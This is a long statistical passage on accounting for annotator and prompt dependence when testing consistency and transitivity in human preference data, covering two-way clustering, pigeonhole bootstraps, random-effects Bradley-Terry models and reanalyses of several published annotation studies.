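Two-way clustering accounts for both sources of dependence. The analyst adds the variance clustered by annotator to the variance clustered by prompt, then subtracts the variance clustered by annotator-prompt pair, which would otherwise be counted twice. Miglioretti and Heagerty suggested this in 2006, and Cameron, Gelbach and Miller arrived at it independently in 2011. In the example, with rho still 0.05 for annotators, the two-way variance is 3.45 + 4.04 − 1 = 6.49 times the iid variance, which lowers the test statistic from 2.04 to 1.49.

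The subtraction occasionally produces a negative variance. MacKinnon and colleagues note that leaving out the subtracted term avoids this and is valid in large samples under some assumptions. If an analyst also clusters by a third factor, such as the model that wrote the answers, the formula has seven terms.

Much of the problem would disappear if half of the annotators saw each prompt's responses in one order and half saw them in the other, because the difference in quality would then cancel within the prompt. In datasets where only one annotator judges each prompt, such as PRISM, clustering by annotator accounts for any dependence within prompts.

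Analysts can also resample the rows and columns of a data table separately and keep the entries where they meet, as Owen (2007) does in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*. For annotation data, the rows could be annotators and the columns prompts. If a resample includes one annotator twice and one prompt three times, that annotator's judgment of that prompt appears six times. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) applies the method to participants who all respond to a small set of items, and gives the chance that any given entry appears at least once as about 40%.

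This bootstrap slightly overestimates the variance. On average, it adds about twice the iid variance to the correct figure, so in the swap test it would give 8.49 times the iid variance instead of 6.49 times, and a standard error 14% too large. Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap can be exact for such data, and Owen considers a mild overestimate acceptable. Ignoring the clusters can be much worse. In a dataset of more than 100 million Netflix film ratings, variation between films contributes about 56,200 times as much to the variance of the average rating as an iid bootstrap would estimate.

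*Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that Owen's method is valid in large samples for averages and many smooth functions of them. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the approach to three or more crossed factors.

### Missing judgments

Annotators sometimes skip comparisons, and the ones they complete may not be typical. If satisficing annotators skip pairs in which neither answer is good enough, the first-listed answer will win more often in the remaining pairs than it would across all pairs. Clustered standard errors do not correct this bias.

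Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, combine a correction for missing annotations with a clustered variance. Their method fits one model that predicts the annotation and another that predicts whether it is present. Each item contributes

predicted value + (observed value − predicted value) / (probability of being observed),

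and the second term is zero if the annotation is missing. The average is approximately right in large samples if either model is correct, which is why statisticians call the method doubly robust. To estimate the variance, the analyst adds up the contributions in each cluster before squaring them.

The method needs information that explains why annotations are missing. In a simulation by Zeng and colleagues, the mean squared error rose from about 0.06 to 2.6 when both models were wrong. With both models right and 10,000 observations, the error was 0.023 for clusters of ten and 0.056 for clusters of 100. In another simulation, only the clustered confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

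They also analysed OpenAssistant, a collection of 81,937 messages in 9,808 branching conversations, after artificially removing some annotations. When the chance of removal depended on the earlier conversation, clustered intervals were at least 10% wider than iid ones. In a simpler analysis, the iid interval for humour missed the true average, while the clustered one contained it.

The clusters in that dataset were conversations, so the results do not show how much annotators' habits matter. An interval 10% wider corresponds to a design effect of 1.21. With about eight messages per conversation, rho would be about 0.03 if all conversations were the same length. The swap test's share of first-listed choices is also an average, so an analyst could apply the method to it directly.

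### Where these corrections fail

If all annotators follow one guideline, clustering by guideline leaves a single cluster. The residuals in that cluster always add up to zero, so the formula cannot estimate a variance. With two versions of the guideline, the t distribution has one degree of freedom and a cut-off of 12.7, which most studies cannot reach.

In 2013, Cha and colleagues knew of no test of the triangle inequalities that avoided the iid assumption. When many annotators each judge every pair, however, an analyst can construct a conservative one. The analyst scores each annotator's contribution to P(ab) + P(bc) − P(ac) and uses a one-sided t-test to check whether the average exceeds 1. The 5% significance level is divided by the number of distinct triangle inequalities, which is two for three options and 20 for five.

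In the earlier example, five of the 100 annotators have cyclic preferences. Those five each score 2 and everyone else scores 1, so the average is 1.05 with a standard error of 0.022. The t-statistic is 2.28, above the cut-off of 1.98 for two inequalities, so this test detects the cycles that the pooled binomial test almost always misses.

This does not solve the problem for the gambling experiments, where researchers tested each person separately, so every test has one cluster. Treating sessions as clusters would require a person's answers in different sessions to be independent, which looks doubtful because Birnbaum's participants gave more similar answers in sessions that were closer together.

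Testing the inequalities jointly could have more power than dividing the 5% level between them, but a bootstrap can then give the wrong cut-off. Suppose two inequalities are exactly at their limits, their estimates are independent, and the test statistic is the sum of the squared violations, each measured in standard errors. The correct 5% cut-off is 4.23. In half of all samples, one estimate will violate its inequality by chance and the other will not. The bootstrap may then treat the other inequality as safely satisfied and use a cut-off as low as 2.71, which would raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 8%. Collecting more data does not help, because the typical distance between an estimate and its limit stays the same when measured in standard errors.

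Changing the standard error cannot reveal inconsistency that averaging has hidden. If half the annotators have cyclic preferences in one direction and half in the opposite direction, their triangle scores of 2 and −1 average 0.5, so the data pass the annotator-level test as easily as the pooled one.

A different score would reveal these cycles. If an annotator judges every pair of K options once, the number of circular triads is

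K(K − 1)(2K − 1)/12 − ½ × (sum of the squared numbers of wins).

With three options, this is 1 for every annotator in the example. But errors produce cycles even among annotators with transitive preferences, so comparing the average count with zero would lead the analyst to class almost any group of people as intransitive. The analyst needs an estimate of how often annotators make errors, which cannot be obtained from the counts alone.

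## Hierarchical models that give each annotator a scale

A hierarchical model, unlike a count of cycles, estimates preferences and noise together. It gives each annotator a separate set of utilities and assumes that all the sets come from one distribution, so data from the whole group improve the estimates for each annotator.

### The random-effects Bradley-Terry model

Böckenholt (2001), in *Hierarchical modeling of paired comparison data*, adds personal tastes to the Bradley-Terry model. As in the model of graded preferences, annotator a's utility for option i is a shared value u_i plus a personal deviation u_ai. The log-odds that this annotator chooses i over j are

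(u_i + u_ai) − (u_j + u_aj).

The deviations follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and the analyst estimates its standard deviation from the data. Standard multilevel software for yes-or-no outcomes can fit the model.

Adding the same number to all of an annotator's utilities does not change the log-odds, so the model cannot show how much anyone likes the options overall. As Cattelan points out, two people can make identical choices even if one likes every option and the other dislikes them all.

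Hierarchical models use partial pooling, a compromise between fitting one scale to everybody, which ignores personal tastes, and fitting a separate scale to each annotator, in which a chance run can look like a strong preference. Suppose annotators choose A over B half the time on average, and their log-odds vary with a standard deviation of 0.4, so that nearly all of them choose A between 31% and 69% of the time. For someone who chose A nine times out of ten, the model's most likely value for the probability of choosing A is 61%. For someone who chose A 90 times out of 100, it is 81%, because there is more evidence that this person is unusual. For someone who chose A all 17 times, it is 70%, whereas a separate fit would give infinite log-odds.

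### One scale, many scales or none

When a pooled test rejects a single utility scale, annotators may have different scales or no scale at all. A larger version of the hierarchical model separates these possibilities. If i is listed first, the log-odds of choosing it are

(u_i + u_ai) − (u_j + u_aj) + c_ij + c_aij + h_a.

Here c_ij is a cyclic preference that all annotators share, c_aij is annotator a's own cyclic preference, and h_a is that annotator's bias towards the first-listed answer. With three options, the shared cyclic preference is a single number c, which raises the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A.

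| Hypothesis | Terms in the model | What would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| One scale for everyone | u_i only | Personal deviations with a variance above zero |
| One scale per annotator | u_i and u_ai | Cyclic or position terms that improve the fit |
| No scale even within an annotator | All terms | Choices that the full model fits badly |

To test for a shared cycle, the analyst fits the model with and without c_ij and compares twice the difference in log-likelihood with a chi-square distribution. For K options, the distribution has (K − 1)(K − 2)/2 degrees of freedom, or one for three options and ten for six. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* makes the same split between scores and cycles for win-loss data totaled by pair. A shared cycle may come from the guideline instead of the annotators' tastes, as it does under the accuracy-and-clarity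 rule.

If half of the annotators have a cycle in one direction and half in the other, c_ij is zero but the variance of c_aij is not. This variance is hard to estimate when each annotator judges each pair only once. Three guesses form a cycle 25% of the time, and no set of Bradley-Terry utilities produces a higher rate, so personal cycles are certain only if the rate is above 25%. Repeated judgments reveal weaker cycles, because a real cycle tends to recur in the same direction. (True-and-error models make a similar separation, with whole preference patterns in place of utilities.)

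In *On the importance of distinguishing between within- and between-subject effects*, Tsai and Böckenholt separate random errors from systematic intransitivity by letting an option's utility depend on the option it is paired with. Cattelan simulated this model with 100 people who each judged all six pairs of four options. The parameter for this dependence had a true value of 0.5, but its standard error averaged 0.41 even with the best estimation method. A study of that size would usually fail to distinguish the dependence from zero.

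Unlike an annotator with cyclic preferences, one with a position bias may still have a good scale, but the utilities alone no longer determine the choice. The analyst can test the average of h_a against zero with an ordinary chi-square test and test the variance of h_a separately.

### Testing whether a variance is zero

The variance of annotators' personal deviations cannot be negative, which changes the test of whether those deviations exist. If annotators share one scale, they will appear slightly more alike than chance predicts in about half of all samples, and the best estimate of the variance is then exactly zero. The likelihood-ratio statistic therefore follows the same mixture as for a single triangle inequality at its limit, with a 5% cut-off of 2.71. Using the ordinary cut-off of 3.84 reduces the test's size to 2.5% and lowers its power unnecessarily.

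More complicated models need other mixtures. Baey and Cournède (2017), in *Likelihood ratio test for variance components in nonlinear mixed effects models*, prove that the mixture depends on whether the random effects are correlated, but not on whether the model is linear. For example, when testing whether to add a second random effect that may be correlated with the first, the statistic follows an equal mixture of chi-square distributions with one and two degrees of freedom, and the cut-off rises to 5.14. *varTestnlme* (2020) describes an R package for such tests.

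These cut-offs assume many independent annotators. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022) reviews work by Crainiceanu and Ruppert, who showed that the usual mixture generally fails when the data do not consist of independent, identically distributed parts. Preference data have this problem if annotators share prompts. A safer approach is to simulate:

1. Fit the model without personal deviations, but keep any prompt effects.
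2. Use it to generate 1,000 artificial datasets with the same annotators, prompts and pairs.
3. Fit both models to each dataset and record the likelihood-ratio statistic.
4. Reject the single shared scale if the real statistic is among the largest 5%.

### Alternatives in Cattelan's review

Thurstone-type models use normal utilities and normal noise instead of the logistic curve. They usually let the utilities be correlated, so that somebody who likes one university more than most people do may also like another. Böckenholt's model allows this too, although simpler software makes the deviations independent. The main drawback is the amount of computation. To find the probability of one person's answers, the software must average over all the utilities that person might have. For the 303 Vienna students and six universities, that means 303 integrals in five dimensions, or in 15 if the software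 works with pairs instead of universities. *Individual differences in paired comparison data* uses repeated simulation to fit such models when there are many options.

The estimated correlations are also easy to misread, because choices depend only on differences between utilities. Cattelan gives two solutions for the student data that fit equally well. In one, the correlation between liking Paris and liking St. Gallen is −0.50, and in the other it is −0.69. The correlation between Barcelona and London changes sign, from 0.06 to −0.06. An analyst should therefore interpret only quantities that are the same in every solution.

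Log-linear models describe dependence directly. For any two comparisons that share an option, they add a term for how strongly a person's answer to one is associated with their answer to the other. Standard software can fit these models, but the number of dependence terms grows quickly, reaching 60 for six options. The R package *prefmod* also lists every possible pattern of answers (32,768 for six options) and cannot handle more than six options.

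Pairwise likelihood avoids the large integrals by multiplying the joint probabilities of pairs of a person's answers. In Cattelan's simulation of the model with opponent effects, full maximum likelihood did best, but the software sometimes stopped at a false solution. The average pairwise estimates were off by at most 16%, compared with 44% for a popular older method that also uses only pairs of answers. Because the product counts each answer several times, the usual chi-square cut-offs do not apply, and the standard errors need a sandwich variance.

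### Students and primates

In Cattelan's correlated model of the student data, the students' own utilities account for about 91% of the variance in their preference for London or Paris, and everything specific to the comparison accounts for the other 9%. This split can be calculated from the published estimates and is the same in both solutions. A single scale for everyone therefore describes these students very poorly, and giving each student a scale leaves much less variance unexplained. Each student judged each pair only once, so the remaining 9% could be momentary noise or a stable reaction to that particular pair.

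Cattelan presents the analysis only as an illustration. Students could answer that they had no preference, and the model treats them all as using this answer in the same way. *Thresholds and Intransitivities in Pairwise Judgments* (Böckenholt, 2001) provides a hierarchical model for such three-way answers. According to Cattelan, a version in which students differ in how readily they choose "no preference" fits better.

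Mattos and Ramos (2021) give a second example in *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package*. They used data from an earlier study in which 18 zoo animals chose between pictures of foods on a touchscreen. They fitted the ordinary and random-effects Bradley-Terry models to each species' data and compared the models using WAIC, a measure of predictive accuracy for which lower values are better.

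| Species | Animals | WAIC, one scale | WAIC, one scale per animal | Standard deviation of personal utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaques | 7 | 7,101.5 | 6,712.6 | 0.58 |
| Chimpanzees | 5 | 7,199.4 | 6,720.0 | 0.72 |
| Gorillas | 6 | 9,767.2 | 8,792.9 | 0.78 |

Giving each animal its own scale improved the predictions for every species. The average gorilla's utility was 0.97 higher for grapes than for carrots, but utilities varied across gorillas with a standard deviation of 0.78 for each food, so about one gorilla in five would prefer carrots. The comparison supports one scale per animal over one per species, but it can't support the second hypothesis over the third, because neither model had cyclic terms. WAIC measures how well a model predicts further choices by the same animals, and a new gorilla's choices would be much harder to predict.

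### Adding prompts and time

A language model may write good code and poor condolence letters, so its utility also depends on the prompt. The analyst can add a deviation w_pi for option i on prompt p:

(u_i + u_ai + w_pi) − (u_j + u_aj + w_pj).

Statisticians call annotators and prompts crossed effects when each annotator judges many prompts and each prompt has several annotators.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used crossed effects to compare stories by models with and without a reasoning step. For each of 18 combinations of models and criteria, seven annotators judged the same 20 pairs of stories. The variance between annotators was larger than the variance between story pairs in 12 of the 18. In six, the estimated variance between story pairs was exactly zero. With only 20 pairs, a small real variance will often produce an estimate of zero,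 so this result does not show that the pairs were interchangeable. The researchers also resampled story pairs and annotators separately as a check. Each analysis compared only two models, so it could not test for cycles.

Leaving annotators' preferences for particular systems out of the model can reverse a conclusion. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators scored eight systems' responses to 290 prompts. The differences between systems were large relative to the residual noise (F = 18.6) but small relative to the annotators' disagreements about which systems were better (F = 0.59, p = 0.76). The second comparison is the right one for conclusions about annotators in general, but with only three annotators it could easily miss a real difference.

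Solving this problem requires random slopes, which let the effect of a variable differ between annotators. A baseline for each annotator, like those in the models of Maurer and colleagues, would not have been enough. In preference data, the personal deviations u_ai act as random slopes for the systems.

To allow for drift, the analyst can replace u_ai with u_ai + v_ai t, where t is the position in the session. The average of v_ai across annotators captures the change they share, and its variance captures how much their changes differ. Each annotator must judge each option both early and late in the session. Otherwise, a change of taste looks like an opponent-specific preference, and the cyclic terms may absorb it.

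### Normal deviations, small samples and priors

Assuming that deviations are normal can lead the test to detect a cycle that no annotator has. Suppose 99 annotators, 33 from each group in the earlier example (with the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B), judge every pair once without error. A normal distribution is symmetric, so if the three shared utilities are equal, each ranking is as likely as its reverse, and the model can give these three rankings a total probability of at most one half. Adding a shared cyclic term raises the total to about 72%. The likelihood-ratio statistic is about 73, against a cut-off of 3.84, so the test strongly rejects the model without the cyclic term.

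The false cycle fades if each annotator judges each pair many times, because each annotator's own answers then outweigh the assumed distribution. The analyst can also detect it by comparing the model's predictions with the raw data. In this example, the model with the cyclic term predicts that about 12% of annotators will give cyclic answers, but none do. A model with several groups of annotators, each with its own utilities, would fit the data without a cyclic term.

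When each annotator makes few judgments, the estimates depend heavily on the assumed distribution. Mattos and Ramos also analysed 153 patients who compared five possible roles in medical decisions, from active to passive. Each patient gave ten answers, so the model had to estimate 765 personal deviations from 1,530 answers. When there are few annotators, the data provide little information about the spread of these deviations. Even if a study measured seven people's deviations perfectly, the 95% interval for the standard deviation would run from 0.64 to 2.2 times the estimate. Some software packages also use penalised quasi-likelihood, a fast approximation that performs badly with yes-or-no data, according to Cattelan.

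Bayesian models also need priors, which describe what values the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. For the patients, the prior for the standard deviation of the personal utilities favoured values below about 1.7, but the estimate was 3.6. The prior probably pulled the estimate down, and refitting the model with a wider prior would show by how much. In another of Mattos and Ramos's examples, the 95% intervals for single utilities were about four units wide, although the ranking of the options was nearly certain. That width depends almost entirely on the prior, because choices do not determine the overall level of the utilities, so intervals for differences between utilities are more useful.

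These intervals cannot test whether personal deviations exist. The prior for a standard deviation allows only values above zero, so its interval will always exclude zero, even if all annotators share one scale. The analyst has to compare models with and without the deviations.

### No preference or a noisy preference

Ghafouri and colleagues object to explaining inconsistency with richer noise models. They accept that such models can describe many patterns, but argue that different kinds of response need different treatment. If someone has no view, the answer carries no information about their values, and a developer should discard or downweight it. If someone forms a view on the spot, the answer is informative as long as the question's wording stays fixed. If the question is faulty, the developer should rewrite it. Modeling all these cases as different amounts of noise hides the reason for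 the inconsistency.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that when the noise can vary between prompts, choices determine only the utility difference divided by the noise. Doubling both leaves every choice probability the same. An annotator who chooses each of two answers half the time may value them equally or may be guessing. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* gives each annotator a quality parameter, but a low value could likewise mean that the annotator was careless or had no opinion.

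Richer models do not have to treat an annotator's lack of preference as part of the noise. A mixture model can include a separate class of annotators who guess, or a probability that any annotator guesses on a given pair, though whether this works depends on the data.

Suppose 60% of judgments favour A. In one population, all annotators have the same weak preference and choose A 60% of the time. In a second, 20% of annotators always choose A and the rest choose at random. If everyone judges the pair twice without remembering their first answer, the two answers match 52% of the time in the first population and 60% in the second, so repeated judgments distinguish them. But the answers also match 60% of the time in a third population, where annotators' chances of choosing A vary smoothly around a mean of 60% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Two judgments per person cannot distinguish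 the second population from the third, but ten can, because about 20% of annotators in the second would choose A every time, compared with about 7% in the third if the chances follow a beta distribution.

The reply therefore works when the absence of a preference leaves a distinctive pattern. It also answers another of Ghafouri and colleagues' points, that inconsistent annotators tended to give lower harm ratings, because a latent class can have its own average as well as its own noise.

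An annotator's estimated scale can't show whether they have a view when people with and without one choose alike. Someone who has carefully concluded that two answers are equally good will choose each half the time, but so will someone who hasn't thought about them, and repeating the judgments won't distinguish the two people. Someone without a view may also follow a simple cue, such as length, so consistently that their choices fit a utility scale.

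Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where a person had given clearly different scores to the same response to the same prompt. One annotator, for example, scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as absent preferences and 14 as preferences formed on the spot, according to whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about. The average difference between scores was similar in the two groups, at 36.5 and 33.1 points, so a latent-class model fitted only to the scores would have had little basis for separating them.

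Latent class models have the same problem when annotators interpret the instructions differently. If some annotators take "helpful" to mean informative and others take it to mean supportive, the model may find two groups with different utilities, but it cannot show whether the groups disagree about values or about what the word means. Researchers can ask annotators what they meant, and can offer separate buttons for "equally good" and "no opinion". Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey results change a lot when people can answer "I don't know".

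### When hierarchical and clustered tests disagree

A clustered test and a hierarchical test can give opposite answers and both be right, because the first checks whether the average choices of a population fit a rule and the second checks whether each annotator's choices do. Only the hierarchical test has to assume a model for the shape of the differences between annotators.

Suppose the shared utilities of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Annotators agree about A and B, but their personal utilities for C vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 3. Each annotator's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model exactly. In the pooled data, A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 61% of the time, so Bradley-Terry predicts that A should beat C 81% of the time. The actual rate is 72%. With enough annotators, a clustered test will correctly reject Bradley-Terry for the pooled choices, because no single scale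 fits them. A hierarchical test will estimate a large variance for C and detect no cyclic terms.

The tests disagree in the other direction when annotators have opposite cycles. Only the hierarchical test can detect these cycles, and only if each annotator judges each pair several times.

An engineer who plans to train one reward model on all annotators' choices should start with the clustered test, since the reward model has to fit the pooled data. Someone deciding whether to remove inconsistent annotators needs the hierarchical test. If the clustered test rejects but a hierarchical model fits well without cyclic terms, removing annotators would only discard people with unusual tastes. Fitting separate scales for different groups would make better use of their judgments.

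## What published consistency results show once dependence is considered

Few published consistency results come with a clustered standard error, but if a paper describes who scored or compared what, readers can often work out roughly how much dependence matters. The same details sometimes show that a figure measures something other than inconsistency, a problem that no standard error can correct.

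### Different scores for similar items

In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two datasets for cases where one person scored two very similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, where people score language models' replies, they found such gaps in 136 of 683 similar pairs (19.9%), but the median annotator's inconsistency rate was 56.4%.

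A pooled rate and a median can differ this much when some annotators contribute many more pairs than others. Suppose two annotators have 100 pairs each, 10% of them inconsistent, and three others have four pairs each, half of them inconsistent. The pooled rate is 12%, but the median annotator's rate is 50%.

This can't explain the gap in PRISM. The 136 cases came from 103 people, 26.6% of the annotators in that analysis. The other 73.4% had no inconsistent pairs, so the median rate across the whole group must be zero. The 56.4% probably describes a much larger set of 43,933 pairs, 54.9% of which Ghafouri and colleagues counted as inconsistent. People in PRISM often score several models' replies to one prompt, so the larger set may consist mainly of pairs of different replies, which annotators have good reason to score differently.

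The smaller set has the same problem, since in 70 of its 136 cases the prompts were identical but the replies were not. Only 65 cases involved the same reply to the same prompt, and in 44 of those the same model had written it both times. If annotators didn't know which model wrote a reply, 65 is the fairer count. Neither 65 nor 44 can be turned into a rate, because the analysis started from inconsistent cases and left out people who scored identical replies similarly.

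Pairs can also share scores. The annotator who scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 accounts for three inconsistent pairs. If somebody scored one greeting nine times at 80 and once at 40, that single odd score would make nine of the 45 pairs inconsistent, a rate of 20%. An iid interval for the PRISM rate, 17% to 23%, is probably too narrow because it treats all 683 pairs as independent. Dependence does not affect the simpler finding that some people gave identical text very different scores.

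### Seven pairs of prompts

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful the same 150 prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues picked seven pairs of similar prompts and compared each person's two ratings within each pair, which gave 673 observations after some exclusions.

They considered three pairs of prompts equivalent and counted a rating difference of more than 30 points as inconsistent. In the other four pairs, they expected one prompt to get a higher rating, and counted the ratings as inconsistent if the other prompt scored more than 15 points higher.

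| Subject of the pair | Expected ratings | Observations | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank executives' education | Equal | 100 | 5.0% |
| Security research | Equal | 90 | 22.2% |
| Nuclear reactor | Equal | 91 | 24.2% |
| Gaining children's trust online | Different | 99 | 3.0% |
| Student records | Different | 95 | 7.4% |
| Animal abuse | Different | 100 | 10.0% |
| Self-injury | Different | 98 | 11.2% |

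Overall, 78 observations (11.6%) were inconsistent, with an iid interval of 9.2% to 14.0%. Clustering by prompt pair and using a t distribution with six degrees of freedom widens the interval to 4.2% to 19.0%. For the three equivalent pairs alone, the rate was 16.7%, with an iid interval of 12% to 21%, but the clustered interval runs from below zero to 44%. These 281 observations therefore provide almost no information about how often people react to wording in general. More annotators would not help much, because the uncertainty comes from having only three pairs.

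The results also depend on the choice of pairs, and one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. For the nuclear reactor pair, the average harm rating was 79.6 for one wording and 64.7 for the other, so many annotators may have noticed a difference that the researcher thought unimportant. The pair about bank executives has the opposite problem, since both prompts averaged 6.2, which left little room for a 30-point difference.

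The published categories also conflict with the averages. For the pair about gaining children's trust, 79.8% of annotators supposedly differed by 16 to 30 points in the expected direction, and 3%, the inconsistent category, by more than 15 points in the opposite direction. Even if all of that 3% had differed by 100 points, the average difference would be at least 9.8 points, but it was only about 6. The category of moderate differences must therefore include people who don't meet its definition, though the inconsistent category may still be correct.

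Ghafouri and colleagues also report that 91% of PluriHarms annotators had at least one difference of 15 points or more, far above the 26.6% in PRISM. The number of pairs per person matters here, because PluriHarms annotators had about seven equivalent pairs each, while PRISM annotators had fewer than two on average. In PluriHarms, 29% of the differences on these pairs exceeded 15 points. If every annotator had a 29% chance of such a difference on each of seven pairs, 91% would show at least one, without anyone being unusually inconsistent.

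In a small follow-up survey, 2 of the 15 participants (about 13%) gave equivalent prompts scores at least 15 points apart. The exact 95% confidence interval for that proportion is 2% to 40%.

### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

The claim that filtering changes 18.6% of majority harm labels comes from a simulation on the PluriHarms ratings. For each prompt, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and checked whether most had rated it above 50. The label changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half.

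Those 28 changes are 18.7% of the 150 prompts, so the published 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two results. Filtering out the less consistent annotators changed only 17 labels, or 11.3%.

Keeping a random half of annotators would also change some labels. If the share of people who rate a prompt above 50 were spread evenly between 0% and 100% across prompts, a random half would change about six of the 150 labels. It would change more if many prompts divided people almost equally, which is likely, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts. Repeating the simulation with random halves would show how many of the 17 changes are related to consistency.

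The measure of consistency is also open to question. It divides the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected in a random group of prompts they rated. Li and colleagues generated prompts at 11 levels of harm, so a theme can contain both mild and serious requests. An annotator who rates a mild privacy question 10 and a serious one 90 will look less consistent than someone who rates both 80.

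Annotators in the more consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average, perhaps partly because people who rate nearly everything in a serious theme close to 100 have little room to vary within it. This comparison uses one average per annotator, so clustering is not the main concern.

Ghafouri and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model to 2,216 values of the inconsistency measure from 97 annotators, with random effects for annotators and themes. They found no personal characteristic that clearly predicted inconsistency. Of the variance those characteristics did not explain, annotators accounted for about 11% and themes for 51%, and the rest was residual. The model therefore gives little support for treating inconsistency as mainly a trait of certain people. It does not cover the rates for similar pairs or the changes in majority labels, so those results are not adjusted for dependence.

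A mixed-effects model can still leave out relevant clusters. Li and colleagues modeled how annotators' traits affect harm ratings, with random intercepts for prompts but not for annotators. Someone's education is the same for all 150 of their ratings, but the model treats those ratings as 150 independent observations about education. With a rho of 0.05, the design effect would be 8.45, and the standard errors would be too small by a factor of 2.9. Li and colleagues reported that ten of 13 traits were significant, which therefore needs checking with annotators as clusters.

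Another result in the same paper is less affected by dependence. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between the harm level they intended for each prompt and the prompt's average rating. They calculated this from the 150 prompts rather than the 15,000 ratings, so each prompt counted once instead of 100 times.

### Repeating judgments after three days

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and chose the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). With each person's number of matches, a reader could calculate a clustered interval directly. Without those counts, a reader can assume that each person repeated about 7.5 comparisons and try several values of rho. The clustered intervals below use a t distribution with nine degrees of freedom.

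| Assumption | 95% interval for agreement |
|---|---|
| iid comparisons | 57% to 79% |
| Ten clusters, rho = 0.05 | 54% to 82% |
| Ten clusters, rho = 0.1 | 52% to 84% |
| Ten clusters, rho = 0.2 | 50% to 86% |

Agreement of 50% would still be better than chance, because annotators could also answer that the two responses were about the same, which they did in about 18% of the study's usable judgments. Someone who initially preferred one response and then answered at random with these frequencies would choose it again only 41% of the time. The study therefore provides reasonable evidence that these annotators' choices were not random, but only a rough idea of how stable other people's choices would be. The ten who returned may also differ from the other participants.

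The researchers also found that people repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones, in 34 of 46 comparisons (73.9%) versus 17 of 29 (58.6%). They cited the low consistency of slight preferences as a reason to train and test their reward model only on strong ones, which left 291 of 673 non-tied judgments. But the difference has a p-value of about 0.17 even if all 75 comparisons are independent. Clustering could raise or lower that value, because the same person may contribute to both groups. The decision may be sensible for other reasons, but this retest is weak support for discarding more than half of the data.

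Each participant judged answers to their own questions, so no two people shared a prompt and clustering by person is enough. When testing the reward model, the researchers handled the dependence among each person's judgments well by never putting the same person's judgments in both the training and test sets.

### Triples that share judgments

Transitivity rates have a different problem, because the same judgment can count many times. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2017), Hui and Berberich asked crowd workers which of two documents was more relevant to a search query. They used 12 queries with 12 documents each and collected at least three judgments of every pair. They combined the judgments by majority vote, weighted by annotators' accuracy where necessary, and checked every set of three documents for transitivity.

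When annotators had to pick a document, an average of 96% of triples were transitive, with no query below 90%. When they could also call the documents equivalent, the average fell to 75%.

Twelve documents form 66 pairs and 220 triples, and the combined judgment on each pair appears in ten triples. If the judgments otherwise follow a perfect ranking, reversing the one between the first and last documents makes all ten of its triples intransitive. The typical query had eight intransitive triples, which a single reversed judgment could produce if the two documents were nine places apart. A confidence interval that treats the 220 triples as independent would therefore be invalid.

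The difference between the two kinds of judgment remains when queries are the unit of analysis. Transitivity was higher without ties for all 12 queries, by an average of 22 percentage points, with an interval of 15 to 28 based on the 12 differences. This interval does not account for dependence created by any annotators who worked on several queries.

The two percentages have different baselines, however. When annotators must choose, coin tosses would make 75% of triples transitive, and no set of choices among 12 documents could bring the rate below 68%. When ties are allowed, random answers with the observed frequencies would make only about 45% transitive, so the 75% observed with ties is much better than chance.

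Transitivity can fail without cyclic preferences when annotators report ties. An annotator may see no difference between A and B or between B and C, but notice that A is better than C. A single utility scale explains this if people report only differences above some threshold. Transitivity held in 98% of triples with no ties and 32% of those with at least two.

Screening the annotators also favoured transitive results. Hui and Berberich removed people who got fewer than 70% of test questions right, and took the correct answers from earlier relevance grades by trained annotators. Grades cannot form cycles, so the test favoured people whose choices followed a similar order. The results show that majority votes from screened annotators can be highly transitive, but not how often any one person's choices are transitive, because different people usually judged the three pairs in a triple.

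### Human data and models' choices

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, assembled 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. They report intransitivity rates for language models choosing between answers (4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5), but they did not test the human preferences for transitivity.

Such a test would reveal little in most of the dataset. At least 95% of the preferences come from SHP-2, a collection of comments from Reddit and Stack Exchange. In SHP-2, a later comment counts as preferred to an earlier one if the later comment has a higher score. Scores are numbers, so these preferences cannot form a cycle, however inconsistent the voters were.

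The model results are also hard to compare with those for crowd workers. Jahan and colleagues left out triples they considered untestable, including some where the third comparison could not create a cycle, so the rates are higher than they would be over all triples. The paper doesn't give the number of triples. If there were 200 per model, the difference between Llama-4 and Gemini-2.5 could easily be due to chance, even before allowing for shared comparisons. Position bias could also contribute. Swapping the answers lowered the accuracy of both models by about two percentage points but barely changed GPT-4o's.

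*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* rejects the null hypothesis that a single utility scale accounts for language models' own choices. If every choice comes from a new query that contains none of the earlier ones, fatigue and memory, which can affect human annotators, cannot explain the rejection, so a single scale can fail without them. A rejection in human data might likewise reflect the choices themselves rather than fatigue or memory.

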